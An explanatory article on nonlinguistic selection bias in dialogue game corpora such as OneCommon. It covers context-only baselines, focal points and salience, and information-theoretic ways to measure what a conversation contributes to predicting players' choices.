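# Nonlinguistic selection bias in dialogue datasets: predicting outcomes without reading the conversation

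## Dialogue games as tests of language understanding

Nonlinguistic selection bias is a pattern in the choices people make in a dialogue game, strong enough that a program can predict those choices without reading the conversation. Dialogue researchers collect large numbers of these games, in which two people chat and then pick an object, guess a picture or agree on a price. A program then has to predict the outcome from the record of the game. The bias weakens accurate predictions as evidence that the program understood the conversation, because some of them may not depend on what the players said.

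*Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) defines a dialogue game as a constructed activity with a clear beginning and end, in which players try to reach a set goal "primarily by means of producing and understanding linguistic material". The word "primarily" matters because players can make some progress by nonlinguistic means, and a program can partly predict the outcome from nonlinguistic information.

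Games appeal to researchers mainly because they are easy to grade. Open-ended chat is hard to grade because almost any remark has many good replies, and de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues (2016) noted in *GuessWhat?!* that no automatic measure of dialogue quality agreed well with human judges. In their game, two people look at the same photograph. The computer secretly assigns one object in it to one player, and the other player asks yes-or-no questions and then guesses the object. The guess is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge the questions. More than 10,000 people took part and produced 155,280 dialogues. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, chose negotiation partly because "success is easy to measure", and paid people 15 cents a dialogue to divide a few books, hats and balls between them.

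Schlangen also argues that games give the designer control over which facts a test requires, since a game can involve only a handful of objects. Tests made of reading passages and questions tend to mix understanding with recall of facts about the world. Games are still used to test current language models. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes clembench, a collection of games such as Taboo in which a model plays both roles. The older corpora are mostly used for a different kind of test, in which the program only has to identify what people chose in games they have already played.

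### Context, conversation and outcome

In tests of this second kind, a program receives a context and a conversation and must predict an outcome. The context is everything the program receives besides the conversation, such as the objects in view, the items on offer or the listed price. When the outcome is one object out of several, researchers call the task target selection. *Deal or No Deal?* is a simple example. Its context is six whole numbers, which give the number of books, hats and balls on the table and the value of each kind to the player whose side the program takes. Its outcome is six more numbers, which give how many of each item each player gets.

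A raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is the chance level, the accuracy of guessing uniformly at random among the possible outcomes. With *n* objects to choose from, it is 1/*n*, or the average of 1/*n* across games if *n* varies. A context-only baseline is a stricter comparison. A researcher trains a predictor on contexts and outcomes, then tests it on new games, withholding the conversation both times. This is a type of partial-input baseline, a predictor that lacks some part of the input the task supposedly requires.

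The best guesser that de Vries and colleagues trained found the right object in 61.3% of test games from the human dialogues, compared with 90.8% for people and 17.1% for random guessing. The comparison did not include a guesser that saw the objects but not the dialogue, so it is unclear how much of the 44-point lead over random guessing came from the dialogue. De Vries and colleagues did run checks of this kind on the other role in the game, the player who answers the questions. A model that received only the question, with no picture or object, was wrong 41% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "no".

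A shortcut is a cue that lets a model answer correctly on a dataset without the ability being tested. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it fell to random guessing when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. A test set from the same source as the training data could not have revealed this, and most dialogue corpora come with that kind of test set.

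### A game with three dots

Suppose two players each see the same three dots, one black, one grey and one nearly white, in random positions. They chat, then each clicks on a dot, and they win if they click on the same one. A researcher collects 100 games, in which the players chose the black dot 60 times, the grey dot 25 times and the nearly white dot 15 times (the numbers are invented).

A random guess is right about 33% of the time, but a predictor that always picks the black dot, without reading the dialogue, is right 60% of the time. A program trained on the dots' positions and shades and the players' choices will learn to favor the darkest dot, because that guess is wrong least often.

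A researcher would find the rule only by comparing the choices with their contexts, not by counting the answers. If each choice is stored as left, middle or right, each position accounts for about a third of the answers, because the black dot moves around. Always picking the most common answer is then no more accurate than guessing at random, so the dataset appears unbiased.

A model that reads the conversation and scores 70 would be 37 points above chance but only 10 above the black-dot rule. Even the 10-point margin only roughly indicates how much the model relied on the conversation. In many of the 60 games where the players chose the black dot, one of them probably typed something like "let's take the black one", so the model could have found the answer from either the words or the shades. The 40 games in which the players chose another dot are more informative, because the rule always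 fails there.

Choosing a black dot is a sensible way for the players to win, because the dot is easy to describe and each player can expect the other to notice it.

### Three sources of the bias

In *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context*, Udagawa and Aizawa (2019) reported a "nonlinguistic selection bias" in OneCommon, their corpus of games with dots. The bias comes from the players' own preferences for certain dots. Some dots have joint saliency, meaning that they are conspicuous to both players, who can therefore converge on them without words.

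Constraints in the setup can determine much of the outcome before anyone speaks, whatever the players prefer. In *Deal or No Deal?* every item goes to exactly one player, so one book, two hats and three balls can be divided in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways, and the players can also walk away. The values narrow the likely outcomes further, because Lewis and colleagues drew them so that every item was worth something to at least one player. If hats are worth nothing to one player, they must be worth something to the partner, so a predictor that sees only the first player's values can reasonably predict that the partner will get the hats.

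Researchers' rules for which games to keep in a corpus and how to label them also constrain the outcome. In *GuessWhat?!* the computer draws the target, but players nearly always found the big objects and found the smallest ones only about 60% of the time, so keeping only the successful games leaves a larger share of big targets than the computer drew. Labeling has a related effect in benchmarks for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. These benchmarks require a model to identify the step that decided a failure from the log of the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. They traced this to a convention of labeling a step at or near the end as decisive when an agent simply gives up. The rule's accuracy fell to near chance on failures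 whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run.

The third source is leakage from accompanying material. A player who has to identify a hidden photograph may also receive a caption written by someone who could see it, and a good enough caption makes the questions unnecessary. Some leaks are much harder to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 agent logs into which the benchmark's makers had planted one error each. As a side effect of the planting, the last step with any written reasoning was the step with the error in 310 of the logs, so choosing that step found the error 99.7% of the time.

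Nonlinguistic selection bias differs from social bias, which is the unequal treatment of groups of people, as in the hiring algorithm favouring men that Geirhos and colleagues mention. It also differs from contamination, in which the test items appear in a model's training data, because a context-only predictor beats chance on games that were not in its training data.

### Questions without pictures, labels from one sentence

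Researchers who study dialogue games took this concern from two neighbouring fields, where it became common around 2017 and 2018. One was visual question answering, in which a program receives a photograph and a question about it. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) tested a model that received only the question, and it was right 48% of the time. Always giving the most common answer, "yes", scored 27%, and the best model that also received the photographs scored 60%. The question-only model did this well because people had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower when there was one. For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" was right 87% of the time.

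Goyal and colleagues also pointed out that balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not fix this problem, because the answers have to vary for each question. Likewise, in the dot game, having left, middle and right win equally often does not help if black wins in most arrangements.

The other field was sentence inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote the second sentences for the SNLI dataset. They tended to use "nobody" or "not" when the sentence had to contradict the first, and a vague word like "animal" when it had to follow. When it had to do neither, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentence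 alone. It got 67% of the SNLI labels right, while always guessing the most common label would have got 34%. They stressed that the skew was in the collection as a whole and that no individual sentence pair was faulty. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extended the test to ten datasets and urged that future dataset reports include it. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of cue in sentences written by language models.

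A predictor tested for bias on picture questions is given the language but not the picture, whereas one tested on a dialogue game is given the objects but none of the language. Any success in the game is therefore harder to mistake for understanding. Udagawa, Yamazaki and Aizawa (2020) cite the work on picture questions in *A Linguistic Analysis of Visually Grounded Dialogues Based on Spatial Expressions*, where they warn that biases in existing datasets let models predict correctly without recognising the linguistic structure.

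Better models have not solved the problem. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six picture benchmarks, and four leading models of the time kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Part of that accuracy comes from general knowledge, and cleaning up the dataset would not remove it. To separate knowledge from quirks of the data, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on four fifths of a test set, scored it on the remaining fifth, repeated this for each fifth, and compared the result with the same model's score before training. On VSI-Bench, whose questions about space come from templates, the model gained 17.9 points. On the knowledge-heavy MMMU it gained almost nothing, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image.

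Careful design helps prevent models from passing a test without using its input. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, reports that GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of its 522 tasks on all three attempts when the media were removed.

### What a baseline can settle

A context-only score above chance proves that a cue exists, but not that a given model relies on it. Xu and Gao tested for this reliance directly. They left each planted error in place and filled the empty steps after it with plausible reasoning, so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the error. Models that they had trained on the benchmark's own labels lost between 31 and 99 points, while general-purpose models without that training lost at most 9. This is a concern for game corpora, where researchers have usually trained the predictor on the same corpus they use to test it.

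Success on partial input can still take some skill. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models that saw only the answer options of an exam question, inferred the question, and solved it. Similarly, a program might predict the black dot without reading the dialogue, by reasoning about what two strangers would settle on.

A baseline that stays at chance is weaker evidence than it looks. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrated this with sentence pairs. The experimenters put one code word in each sentence, chosen so that the two words together determined the label but neither did alone. No one-sentence baseline could beat chance, yet a model with both sentences could get every label right without doing any inference. The dot game allows a similar shortcut. A program can look for the word "black" in the chat and pick the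 black dot, even when a player has written "not the black one". No context-only baseline will detect this shortcut, because it requires both the words and the dots.

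## People's choices in the OneCommon dot game

The game with three dots is a simplified version of OneCommon, the game in which Udagawa and Aizawa first reported nonlinguistic selection bias. In OneCommon, the two players see slightly different sets of dots, so a player who proposes "the black one" may be talking about a dot that the partner cannot see.

### The rules

Each player sees a flat board of scattered dots through a circular window. The windows are the same size but have slightly different centres, and each contains seven dots. Four, five or six dots appear in both windows, and neither player knows which. The whole board has 8 to 10 dots, according to *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2021), a later study of the same game. This follows from the overlap, since two windows that share four dots contain 7 + 7 − 4 = 10 different dots. The dots differ only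 in horizontal position, vertical position, size and shade of grey.

The players take turns typing messages, and then each picks one dot without seeing the other's choice. They win if they pick the same dot.

In one winning game, the first player reported three dots in a line, with the largest and darkest in the middle. The partner had no such line but had a large grey dot under a small darker one. The first player asked whether the larger dot was slightly to the left. The partner confirmed this and proposed the larger dot, which both players picked.

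Udagawa and Aizawa wanted a game in which players would find it hard to reach an understanding. In many earlier games, both players saw the same picture, or the objects fell into neat categories such as red and blue. In OneCommon, sizes and shades vary continuously, so one player's "dark grey" may be the other's "almost black". The partial overlap of the players' windows matters even more. If both players could see everything, they would win trivially by always typing "select the darkest dot". Udagawa and Aizawa pointed this out themselves, so they knew from the start that conspicuous dots offered an easy way to win. Partial overlap makes this strategy unreliable. In games with four shared dots, a player's darkest dot is also in the partner's window only 4/7 (57%) of the time, and two silent players who each picked their own darkest dot would match in only 40% of games.

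### How the researchers collected the games

Udagawa and Aizawa recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each pair had 20 seconds to read an example and up to six minutes to play. Players earned 30 cents, plus 5 cents if they won. In a trial run, many workers ignored the instructions or played badly, so the researchers stopped players from picking a dot during the first minute and told them to be very sure they had found a dot in common. They also reviewed every game by hand and sent workers advice on how to play better. They kept 6,760 of the 6,839 completed games.

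A game could be kept in the dataset whether the players won or lost. Players won 66% of the games with four shared dots, 77% with five and 87% with six. Overall, they won 5,191 games, or about 77%.

A typical OneCommon game had about five messages of about 12 words each. Messages averaged about five words in MutualFriends, an earlier game in which players compare private lists to find a friend they have in common. OneCommon players also hedged far more, using words such as "slightly" and "somewhat" about nine times per 100 messages, compared with once per 10,000 messages in MutualFriends. The players were clearly using language to solve the problem, so any bias in their choices arose while they were really communicating.

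For each board, the computer chose the position, size and shade of every dot at random, with every permitted value equally likely. The only restriction was that dots could not be too close together. Udagawa and Aizawa chose random sampling to encourage variety in what people said and how they played.

The 6,760 games used 6,759 different boards, so only one board was used twice. The two pairs who played on it solved it in different ways, but one repeat is too little to show how often different pairs would settle on the same dot. A researcher could measure that directly by giving one board to a hundred pairs, but with OneCommon they can only look for tendencies across thousands of different boards.

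### What the players picked

Players chose darker dots in 62.7% of picks and larger dots in 54.3%, so size mattered less than shade. Udagawa and Aizawa plotted the picks against shade and size and found that players were most likely to choose dots near the ends of each range. A very pale dot could therefore be more popular than a medium grey one, even though players favoured dark dots overall.

The preference for darker dots would not help much with prediction by itself. A window contains about 3.5 darker dots on average. If players had chosen evenly among them, a predictor that named any one darker dot would have been right about 18% of the time (62.7% divided by 3.5), compared with about 14% for a random guess among all seven dots. The preference for extremes is more useful because it can narrow the choice to one or two dots.

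Udagawa and Aizawa attributed these preferences to joint saliency. They suggested that the geometry of the dots might create other kinds of preference, since a dot can stand out by its place in a pattern as well as by its shade. They did not measure these other preferences.

### Focal points

The idea of joint saliency comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. He asked how people coordinate when they cannot communicate. For example, a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store each want to go wherever the other will go. Each person's choice depends on predicting the other's, so they need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

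Schelling tried a set of puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample of people. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked to mark one square in a four-by-four grid, 24 out of 41 marked the top left corner. Two people marking squares at random would match about 6% of the time, but two people drawn at random from his sample would have matched at least a third of the time.

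He concluded that most focal points have "some kind of prominence or conspicuousness", but that being unique is just as important. He tested this with maps on which people had to find each other. People went to the crossroads when a map had many houses and one crossroads, but most went to the house when it had one house and many crossroads. On one map with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

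OneCommon players preferred extremes, possibly because they are unique. A window has only one darkest dot and one palest dot, but it may have several medium grey ones. If a player proposes "the medium grey one", their partner might pick a different dot.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work to explain how the meanings of words could be conventional when nobody had ever explicitly agreed on them. He started from the coordination problem, in which several people each choose an action and the result depends on what all of them do. He was interested in equilibria, combinations of actions in which no one could have done better by acting differently alone. OneCommon fits this description because if both players pick the same shared dot, either of them would turn a win into a loss by switching alone. A board with five shared dots therefore has five winning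 equilibria, all with the same bonus.

Lewis described a salient equilibrium as one that "stands out from the rest by its uniqueness in some conspicuous respect". It need not be better than the others and could even be worse. People may choose it as a last resort, because they have no other reason to prefer anything. They may also choose it because they expect others to do so, or because they expect others to expect it. A OneCommon player can therefore have a good reason to pick the darkest dot without preferring dark dots.

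### Why salience matters when players can talk

Unlike Schelling's subjects, OneCommon players can talk to each other. Lewis regarded explicit agreement as an especially effective way to coordinate because it gives people strong expectations about each other's actions. Players who can agree on a dot would therefore seem to have little need for a focal point.

Players still have to decide which dot to propose and describe it to someone with a different view, so the bias may also arise because some dots are easier to describe. Udagawa and Aizawa (2019), in *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding*, had annotators mark which dots each phrase in the winning games referred to. Among the words they list, "black" had the strongest correlation with exact agreement between annotators (0.145), while "medium" had a weak negative correlation (−0.041). These correlations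 are small, but consistent with black dots being easier to talk about.

The choice statistics cannot separate the two explanations, because the record of a pick is the same either way.

Lewis's account also suggests that players could develop habits across games. He argued that precedent makes a solution salient, because what worked last time stands out the next time. A worker who won several games by proposing dark dots might keep doing so, and new partners might pick up the habit. Whether this happened in OneCommon is hard to tell, since Udagawa and Aizawa didn't report how many workers played. In a sequel with moving dots, 462 people played 5,617 games, an average of about 24 each, which would be enough to form a habit.

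The sequel gives clearer evidence that players follow precedent within a single game. In *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments*, Udagawa and Aizawa (2021) had pairs play up to five rounds, with the dots moving and the windows shifting between picks. When the dot from the last successful round was still in both windows, the players agreed again 95% to 98% of the time and needed fewer messages than in the first round. They often picked the same dot again. In these cases, a program given the previous pick and the conversation predicted the new pick correctly 96.6% of the time.

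Movement also seems to have helped players agree in the first round. In games with four shared dots, they won 73.4% of first rounds, compared with 65.8% of the original games. Udagawa and Aizawa credit the extra information that movement provides. In Lewis's terms, movement gives each dot another way to be unique. However, workers in the sequel also earned more for success and needed a strong record on the site, so movement may not explain the whole difference.

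### Predicting the picks

Udagawa and Aizawa set up a target selection task to find out how much a program could learn from the conversations. The context is one player's window, and the outcome is that player's pick. Each game supplies two examples, one for each player, so the corpus contains 13,520 examples. They used 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

The context consists of four properties for each of the seven dots, giving 28 numbers scaled to between −1 and 1. Udagawa and Aizawa tried two ways of processing it. The simpler was a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that combines its inputs using adjustable weights. It receives the 28 numbers as they are, so it has to learn that a dot's shade matters mainly relative to the other dots' shades.

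The second was a Relation Network, which makes such comparisons easier to learn. Seven dots form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. The program runs every pair through the same small network, *g*, and supplies the sum of the results as extra input. This input is the sum of *g*(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ) over all the pairs, where *d*ᵢ is the four numbers describing dot *i*.

The researchers converted the conversation to lower case, replaced any word that occurred fewer than ten times with a single placeholder, and marked who was speaking. A recurrent network, which processes words in order and updates a running summary, then went through the text both forwards and backwards. A final network combined this summary with the processed context and gave each dot a probability. Training adjusted the weights to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the dot the player picked. This penalty is zero when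 *p* is 1 and grows quickly as *p* approaches zero.

The context-only baselines had the same design, minus the part that processed the conversation. Because a network's result depends partly on its random starting weights, the researchers trained each version ten times with different random seeds. These were the average scores on the full test set:

| Predictor | Correct picks (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14.28 |
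| Context only, multilayer perceptron | 27.90 ± 0.6 |
| Context only, Relation Network | 31.94 ± 0.9 |
| Context and conversation, multilayer perceptron | 40.27 ± 1.3 |
| Context and conversation, Relation Network | 43.09 ± 0.8 |

The better context-only network was right more than twice as often as a random guess, beating chance by 17.7 percentage points. The best network with access to the conversation beat chance by 28.8 points, so a program could get more than half of that gain without any language.

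The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the ten seeds. They measure variation due to the starting weights but not due to the selection of test games, which adds roughly another percentage point of uncertainty with about 1,350 test examples. Neither source of error is large enough to explain the gap between the context-only networks and random guessing.

Udagawa and Aizawa ran significance tests on the uncorrelated test set, because the two players in a game usually picked the same dot and their two examples are therefore not independent. On this set, all four networks scored within two points of their averages on the full set. The context-only networks beat random guessing (*p* < 10⁻⁷), by a margin that would almost never arise by chance. Adding the conversation improved the scores further (*p* < 10⁻⁹). The Relation Network's advantage over the simpler network was not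 significant (*p* > 0.1).

The study found strong evidence that the dots alone carried information about people's picks and that the conversations added more. The significance tests do not show that 31.94% is the best a program could do from the dots alone. The networks were small, and the researchers deliberately did little tuning. A more capable context-only network might do better, which would leave less for the conversation to explain.

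### How well people did

Two annotators tried the task on 100 examples from the uncorrelated test set. Their average accuracy was 82.5%, about 40 points higher than the best network's. The margin of error for a sample this small is about 7 points either way, much less than that gap.

The annotators scored 90.79% on the 76 of the 100 examples that came from games the players had won. Together with their overall score, this implies that they were right about 56% of the time on the other 24. Those examples are harder because at least one player had misunderstood something, so a player may have picked a different dot from the one the conversation clearly described.

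Udagawa and Aizawa did not report a score for people who saw the dots but not the conversation. People have their own sense of which dots stand out, so they might have beaten the context-only networks. Without that score, there is no way to tell how much of the annotators' 82.5% depended on reading the conversation.

### "Minimal bias by design"

A year later, two of the same researchers and a colleague (Udagawa et al.) recommended OneCommon as a corpus that "contains minimal bias by design". They reasoned that the dots have no categories a program could exploit and that the dots' properties come from uniform distributions. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 results if "bias" includes bias in people's choices.

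Uniform sampling controls which dots appear on the board, but not which ones people pick. Suppose *p*(*i* | *c*) is the share of players who would pick dot *i* in context *c*. The best context-only predictor always predicts the dot with the largest share, so its accuracy is the average, over all contexts, of the largest *p*(*i* | *c*). That average equals 1/7 only if players have no preference in any context. If players always picked the darkest dot, for example, a program could predict every pick, however evenly the researchers had sampled the shades.

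The 2020 description makes more sense given the problem Udagawa and colleagues were trying to avoid. They mainly wanted to know whether programs could work out what individual phrases refer to. Photographs can make this too easy, because a program may need only the word "dog" from a long description if the picture contains one dog. Random grey dots avoid this problem, so OneCommon is a real improvement in that respect.

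Even so, a preference for dark dots could help a program with individual phrases. In the same 2020 study, the researchers checked whether the dots that a program chose for a phrase fitted relations such as "darker" and "to the left of". They noticed that a program could often satisfy "darker" by choosing a very dark dot, without working out what it should be darker than. In 1,805 cases the correct answer satisfied the relation even when the researchers ignored the object of comparison, and the object mattered in only 796 cases. The program satisfied 69.6% of relations in the first group and 65.3% in the second. That difference is small, so the program probably gained little from the easier cases, though they were more than twice as common as the harder ones.

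### Is saliency a flaw in the data?

One could argue that this bias does not need fixing, because people do rely on what stands out when they communicate, and a corpus of human conversation ought to reflect that. Lewis's theory supports this view, since it explains language by the same kind of mutual expectation that leads people to a focal point. In their 2019 study, Udagawa and Aizawa presented the bias as one of several phenomena of human communication and said that it "needs consideration", but did not propose to remove it.

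Saliency also affects what words mean. OneCommon players often wrote "black" for the darkest dot in view, even when it was dark grey. A partner who took the word literally would find no such dot, so the partner has to consider which dot stands out enough for someone to call it black. A program with no sense of saliency would therefore be worse at understanding language, and a corpus in which people chose dots evenly would record an unnatural way of playing.

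This objection is a good argument for keeping the games as they are, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the scores. Udagawa and Aizawa introduced target selection as a "natural language understanding task", and a context-only network scores 32% without any language input. A cue can be a natural part of human behaviour and still be a shortcut. The objection would succeed if the aim were to predict what people will pick, or to build a good partner for them, because a sense of which dots are conspicuous would then be part of the ability being tested.

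There is also reason to doubt that the context-only networks learned anything about *joint* saliency. Each network received one player's window and no information about which dots the partner could see. It could learn that people often pick very dark dots, but it would have learned a preference for small dots near the bottom just as readily if people had shown one. The networks' scores are therefore not evidence that they can reason about what a partner will notice.

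Udagawa and Aizawa were stricter about saliency in their follow-up paper. They discarded 187 of the 5,804 games they collected because the players had clearly violated the instructions, for example by guessing too early. They also call it ineffective to rely only on colour, size or absolute position in one's own view, as some players did. It is ordinary good play to propose the darkest dot and then check that the partner has it, but relying on its darkness alone ignores the possibility that the partner cannot see it.

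The original corpus can be used to study this difference because it records both players' windows for every game. In games with four shared dots, the darkest dot in a player's window should be missing from the partner's about 43% of the time. If players respond to what is conspicuous to both of them, they should usually drop that dot once they learn the partner can't see it. If they keep picking it, the preference is individual. The published choice statistics combine games where the partner can see the darkest dot with games where the partner can't, so they cannot show which happened.

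## Measuring what the conversation adds

The OneCommon networks predicted people's picks better with the conversation than without it. The difference between the two scores is an obvious measure of what the conversation added. Probability theory helps explain what this difference represents and why it is not the share of a program's correct answers that is due to reading.

### The context as a prior

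Let *c* be the context, *w* the words of the conversation and *y* a possible outcome. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

p(y | c, w) ∝ p(y | c) × p(w | y, c)

The prior, p(y | c), is the probability of the outcome given the context alone. The likelihood, p(w | y, c), is the probability that players would type these words if they were going to choose that outcome. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide each product by the sum of all the products.

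Suppose three dots are in view, and players pick the large one in 60% of such games and each of the others in 20%. One player types "the small one". With invented likelihoods, the calculation is:

| Dot | Prior | Likelihood of "the small one" | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Smallest | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Fairly small | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

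The words make the smallest dot the best guess, but the prior still affects the probabilities. If all three dots had started equally likely, the smallest would have ended at 0.62 and the large one at only 0.08.

A context-only baseline is trained to estimate the prior, which is the probability of each outcome before reading the conversation. Nonlinguistic selection bias means that some outcomes are more likely under this prior, and a good reader should take that into account. If a player's message fits two dots equally well, the prior is the only basis for choosing between them.

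Cognitive scientists have measured a prior of this kind in people. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, showed people three objects and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant. Some participants learned the speaker's word, such as "blue". Another 276 people learned only that the speaker had used a word they did not know, so they had to bet on the object the speaker seemed most likely to mention. Frank and Goodman used these bets as the prior and combined them with a likelihood that assumed speakers prefer words that fit few objects. The combined predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the bets of people who knew the word. The correlation was 0.87 without the predictions of 0% and 100%, where the word had ruled an object out or left no alternative.

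The unknown-word condition is effectively a context-only baseline that tests people instead of a program. A similar condition in OneCommon would give the missing score for people who see only the dots.

Frank and Goodman left out another baseline, a listener who takes the word literally and then chooses among the matching objects according to the prior. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, added one and found that it fitted people's answers as well as the full model. They calculated that reasoning about the speaker's choice of word could single out an object in only about 17% of the original trials. They also discuss a replication that used only such trials. In one display, with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, the word "circle" should have suggested the green one, because a speaker who meant the blue circle could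 have said "blue". However, 65% of responses favoured the blue circle, which was also the favourite when the word was unknown. The correlation of 0.99 was therefore much weaker evidence of reasoning about speakers than it had seemed.

### Counting information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. The entropy of the outcome given the context, H(Y | C), is the average of −log₂ p(y | c), and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Conditional mutual information is the average amount by which the words reduce that uncertainty:

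I(Y; W | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, W)

In the three-dot example, the entropy is 1.37 bits before anyone types and 1.46 bits after "the small one". The message leaves the reader slightly less certain because it makes the favourite less likely without producing a clear replacement. A single message can increase uncertainty, but uncertainty cannot increase on average across all the messages that players might send.

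To complete the calculation, we can group everything else players might type into a single alternative message, with likelihoods of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Players then type "the small one" in 30% of games, and in the other 70% the entropy falls to 0.96 bits. The average entropy after a message is 1.11 bits, so the conversation adds 0.26 bits of information. The accuracy of the best guess rises from 60% to 70%.

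A conversation can carry information without raising accuracy. If the large dot remained the best guess after every possible message, the words could still make the reader more confident in some games and less confident in others, but accuracy would stay at 60%. The published OneCommon results are accuracies, so they do not capture this kind of contribution.

### What a given program can extract

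Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, these carry as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted versions do, because such a reader could break the code. In practice, most readers would learn nothing from the encrypted versions.

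Their solution was to limit the reader to a family of predictors, *V*, such as all neural networks of a certain design. The entropy Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log *f*[x](y) that any predictor *f* in the family can achieve, where *f*[x](y) is the probability that *f* gives to the true outcome after receiving *x*. Usable information, or *V*-information, is the improvement over having no input at all, which the formula marks with ∅:

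Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If the family of predictors contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a more limited family, decrypting a message can create usable information, which is impossible under Shannon's definition. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so that extra input never makes the best achievable score worse.

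For a dialogue game, the relevant quantity is the usable information in the words beyond what the context already provides. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied the formula:

Iᵥ(W → Y | C) = Hᵥ(Y | C) − Hᵥ(Y | C, W)

A method developed to study what the layers of a language model encode can also measure what a conversation adds to the context. A researcher trains one predictor on the context and the words, trains another on the context with a constant in place of the words, and compares their losses on new games.

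Hewitt and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of testing two inputs separately and comparing the results. In the dot game, that would mean comparing a words-only program with a context-only one. A program that receives "the black one" but no dots cannot tell which dot is black, so it would probably score near chance, well below the context-only program. The words would then seem worthless, even though they are very useful when combined with the dots. Udagawa and Aizawa avoided this mistake by giving their second set of networks both inputs.

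A researcher can also calculate usable information for a single game, using a measure from *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021). In the three-dot example, "the small one" gives log₂(0.53 / 0.2), or about 1.4 bits, if the players pick the smallest dot. If they pick the large one, the value is about −1.6 bits, because the words made the right answer seem less likely to the reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses these measures to test whole datasets for unwanted cues.

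All these quantities depend on the family of predictors. Enlarging the family never raises either entropy, but it can increase or decrease the difference between them. Any figure for what the conversation adds in OneCommon therefore applies only to a particular kind of network.

### Splitting the OneCommon score

On the uncorrelated test set, which contains only one example from each game, a random guess is right 14.28% of the time. Udagawa and Aizawa report that their Relation Network scored 30.22% from the dots alone and 44.00% with the conversation. With the conversation, the network scored 29.72 points above chance. The context-only network scored 15.94 points above chance, or 54% of that gain, and the conversation added the other 13.78.

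The same arithmetic works for their simpler network, and for a smaller test set made up only of games the players won:

| Network and test set | Above chance without words | Added by the words | Share reachable without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network, all games | 15.94 | 13.78 | 54% |
| Multilayer perceptron, all games | 14.46 | 12.15 | 54% |
| Relation Network, won games | 18.12 | 17.04 | 52% |
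| Multilayer perceptron, won games | 15.31 | 14.23 | 52% |

The share is fairly stable across the four rows, but a better reader would lower it and make the context look less important, even if the games stayed the same. The annotators averaged 82.5%, about 68 points above chance, and 15.94 points is only 23% of that.

The words and the context often point to the same dot, as when players agree on "the black one", so the scores do not show that the dots account for 54% of the Relation Network's success and the words for 46%.

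Suppose that in a game with three dots, players pick the darkest 60% of the time and always describe their pick perfectly. One program finds the dot that matches the description, without favoring dark dots. Another starts from the darkest dot and changes its answer only if the description rules that dot out. Both score 100%, and a baseline that sees only the dots scores 60%. For both programs, the baseline accounts for 40% of the score above chance (33%), even though the first program never used players' preference for dark dots.

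Subtracting one accuracy from another also hides how many answers changed. Xu and Gao point out that the difference equals gains (the share of examples that only the full model gets right) minus losses (the share that only the baseline gets right). On AFTraj, a benchmark of agent logs, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that read one step at a time each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of those errors were the same. Each found 46 that the other missed.

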